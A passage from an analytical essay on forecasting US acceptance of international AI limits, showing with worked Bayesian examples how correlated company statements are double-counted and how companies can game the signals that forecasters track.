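
new odds = 2 × 1 / 19 = 2 / 19

new probability = 2 / (2 + 19) ≈ 9.5%.

Now suppose four companies make such statements in one week. A forecaster who treats them as independent multiplies the odds by 2 four times, which is 16 in all:

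new odds = 16 / 19

new probability = 16 / (16 + 19) ≈ 46%.

When several companies respond to the same event, a forecaster who treats their statements as independent counts the same evidence several times. For example, a forecaster might start with a 5% probability that the US will accept a limit on AI. In this example, an alarming AI incident happens in 80% of the cases in which the US goes on to accept the limit and in 40% of the cases in which it doesn't. Four companies all speak out if the incident happens, and none does otherwise. Each statement alone has a likelihood ratio of 80/40, or 2. Multiplying the four ratios would raise the estimate to about 46%. But because the statements always come together, the ratio for all four is still 2, and the correct estimate is 9.5%.

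If the forecaster's prior already accounted for the incident, the statements would not change the 5% estimate.

Real companies don't react so mechanically, so a second or third statement may carry a little information of its own. A forecaster could give the first statement its full ratio of 2 and each of the other three a ratio of 1.1. The combined ratio is then

2 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 2.66,

which raises the estimate to about 12%. The choice of 1.1 is a judgment, but any value near 1 gives an answer much closer to 9.5% than to 46%.

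Even a likelihood ratio of 2 is too high for most of the November statements. If a company would make a statement with probability *q* when no limit is coming, the ratio can't exceed 1/*q*, because the probability of the statement when a limit is coming is at most 1. A ratio of 2 is therefore possible only if the company would have stayed silent at least half the time when no limit was coming. Anthropic would not have stayed silent that often. If it would have asked for limits nine times in ten even with no limit coming, its ratio can't exceed about 1.11.

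The events that probably prompted the statements were also old news. The hacking incidents had been public since the summer, and the election had taken place nearly four weeks earlier. VandeHei and Allen noted that the appeals would sound familiar, since the same leaders had said similar things in September. They also reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release. That information was newer, but it had still come out just before Thanksgiving, a few days before the statements. A combined ratio of about 1.1 for all four seems fair, which would raise a 5% forecast to 5.5%.

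### Which observations would matter more

Some company actions would justify a much larger update. The table ranks four of them, using the same hypothesis, the same 5% prior and, again, illustrative ratios.

| Observation | Likelihood ratio | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent of binding rules backs an international limit | 6 | 24% |
| A company lobbies for a named treaty text | 4 | 17% |
| A company accepts inspectors it can't choose or dismiss | 2 | 9.5% |
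| A regular supporter makes another general appeal | 1.1 | 5.5% |

Meta is the obvious opponent to watch for a reversal. It would have to support an agreement with penalties, since it has already joined a voluntary accord. The ratio of 6 for such a reversal is lower than the 10 used earlier for Meta's support of a domestic law, because companies know more about what Congress will do than about the prospects of a treaty that also depends on Beijing.

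A company's quarterly lobbying report would show lobbying on a treaty as the name of a text, probably with the State Department among the institutions contacted. Most of the information would come from the text's existence, which means governments have started drafting, so a forecaster already following the negotiations should use a ratio lower than 4. The form wouldn't show whether the company supported the text, but opposition would also be evidence that the company took the treaty seriously.

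Accepting inspection ranks lower because it reveals more about the company than about the government. It would still weaken one argument against a treaty, that inspectors can't work inside a laboratory without exposing its secrets. The evaluators now inside Anthropic don't count as such inspectors, since the company invited them and can end their access. The auditors under the White House accord don't either, because the companies appear free to choose them.

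When a company regularly supports international limits on AI, another general appeal for them should barely change a forecast, but silence could matter more. Suppose Anthropic had a 95% chance of calling for limits in a given period if they were coming, and a 90% chance if they were not. Its silence would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.5 (5% divided by 10%) and would lower a forecast of 5% to 2.6%.

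A government decision to open negotiations would outweigh everything in the table.

### When companies know that forecasters are watching

A measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to aim at it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Company signals are especially prone to this problem because companies produce most of the evidence themselves. Wang and colleagues point out that companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. Some of these responses may be real improvements, but a company can also raise its score by writing a better document.

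Suppose that when nobody pays attention to lobbying reports, companies name a treaty in them in 20% of cases where the US is about to accept a limit and in 5% of cases where it isn't. A mention of the treaty then has a likelihood ratio of 4. Now suppose a newspaper starts ranking companies by whether they lobby for treaties, and half of those that would have left the treaty out add a line about it. The percentages rise to 60% and 52.5%, and the ratio falls to 1.14. A forecaster who kept using 4 would raise a 5% estimate to 17% after seeing a mention, when the evidence supports only 5.7%.

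Companies could distort the other observations with similar tricks. A company could announce support for a treaty it opposes, knowing that the Senate will reject the treaty, or welcome inspectors on terms that keep them away from its newest models. Companies could also hide their real positions by moving their lobbying to trade associations, so a forecaster would learn less from their silence too.

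Company statements are even less reliable as evidence if officials use the forecasts. If a senator thinks companies' support makes a treaty likely, and therefore worth working on, a company that wants the treaty has a reason to exaggerate the industry's support. A company that wants to delay a national law also has a reason to do this if it expects the treaty to fail.

Forecasters can prefer evidence that is hard to fake or that companies produce for another purpose, such as DuPont's decisions about how much to spend on substitutes for CFCs. They can also recheck each ratio against what governments later did, and lower it when companies start to send a signal more often but governments don't change what they do. For the White House accord, they could record whether an auditor's findings ever delay a release, and ignore whether all six companies have hired an auditor by 31 December.
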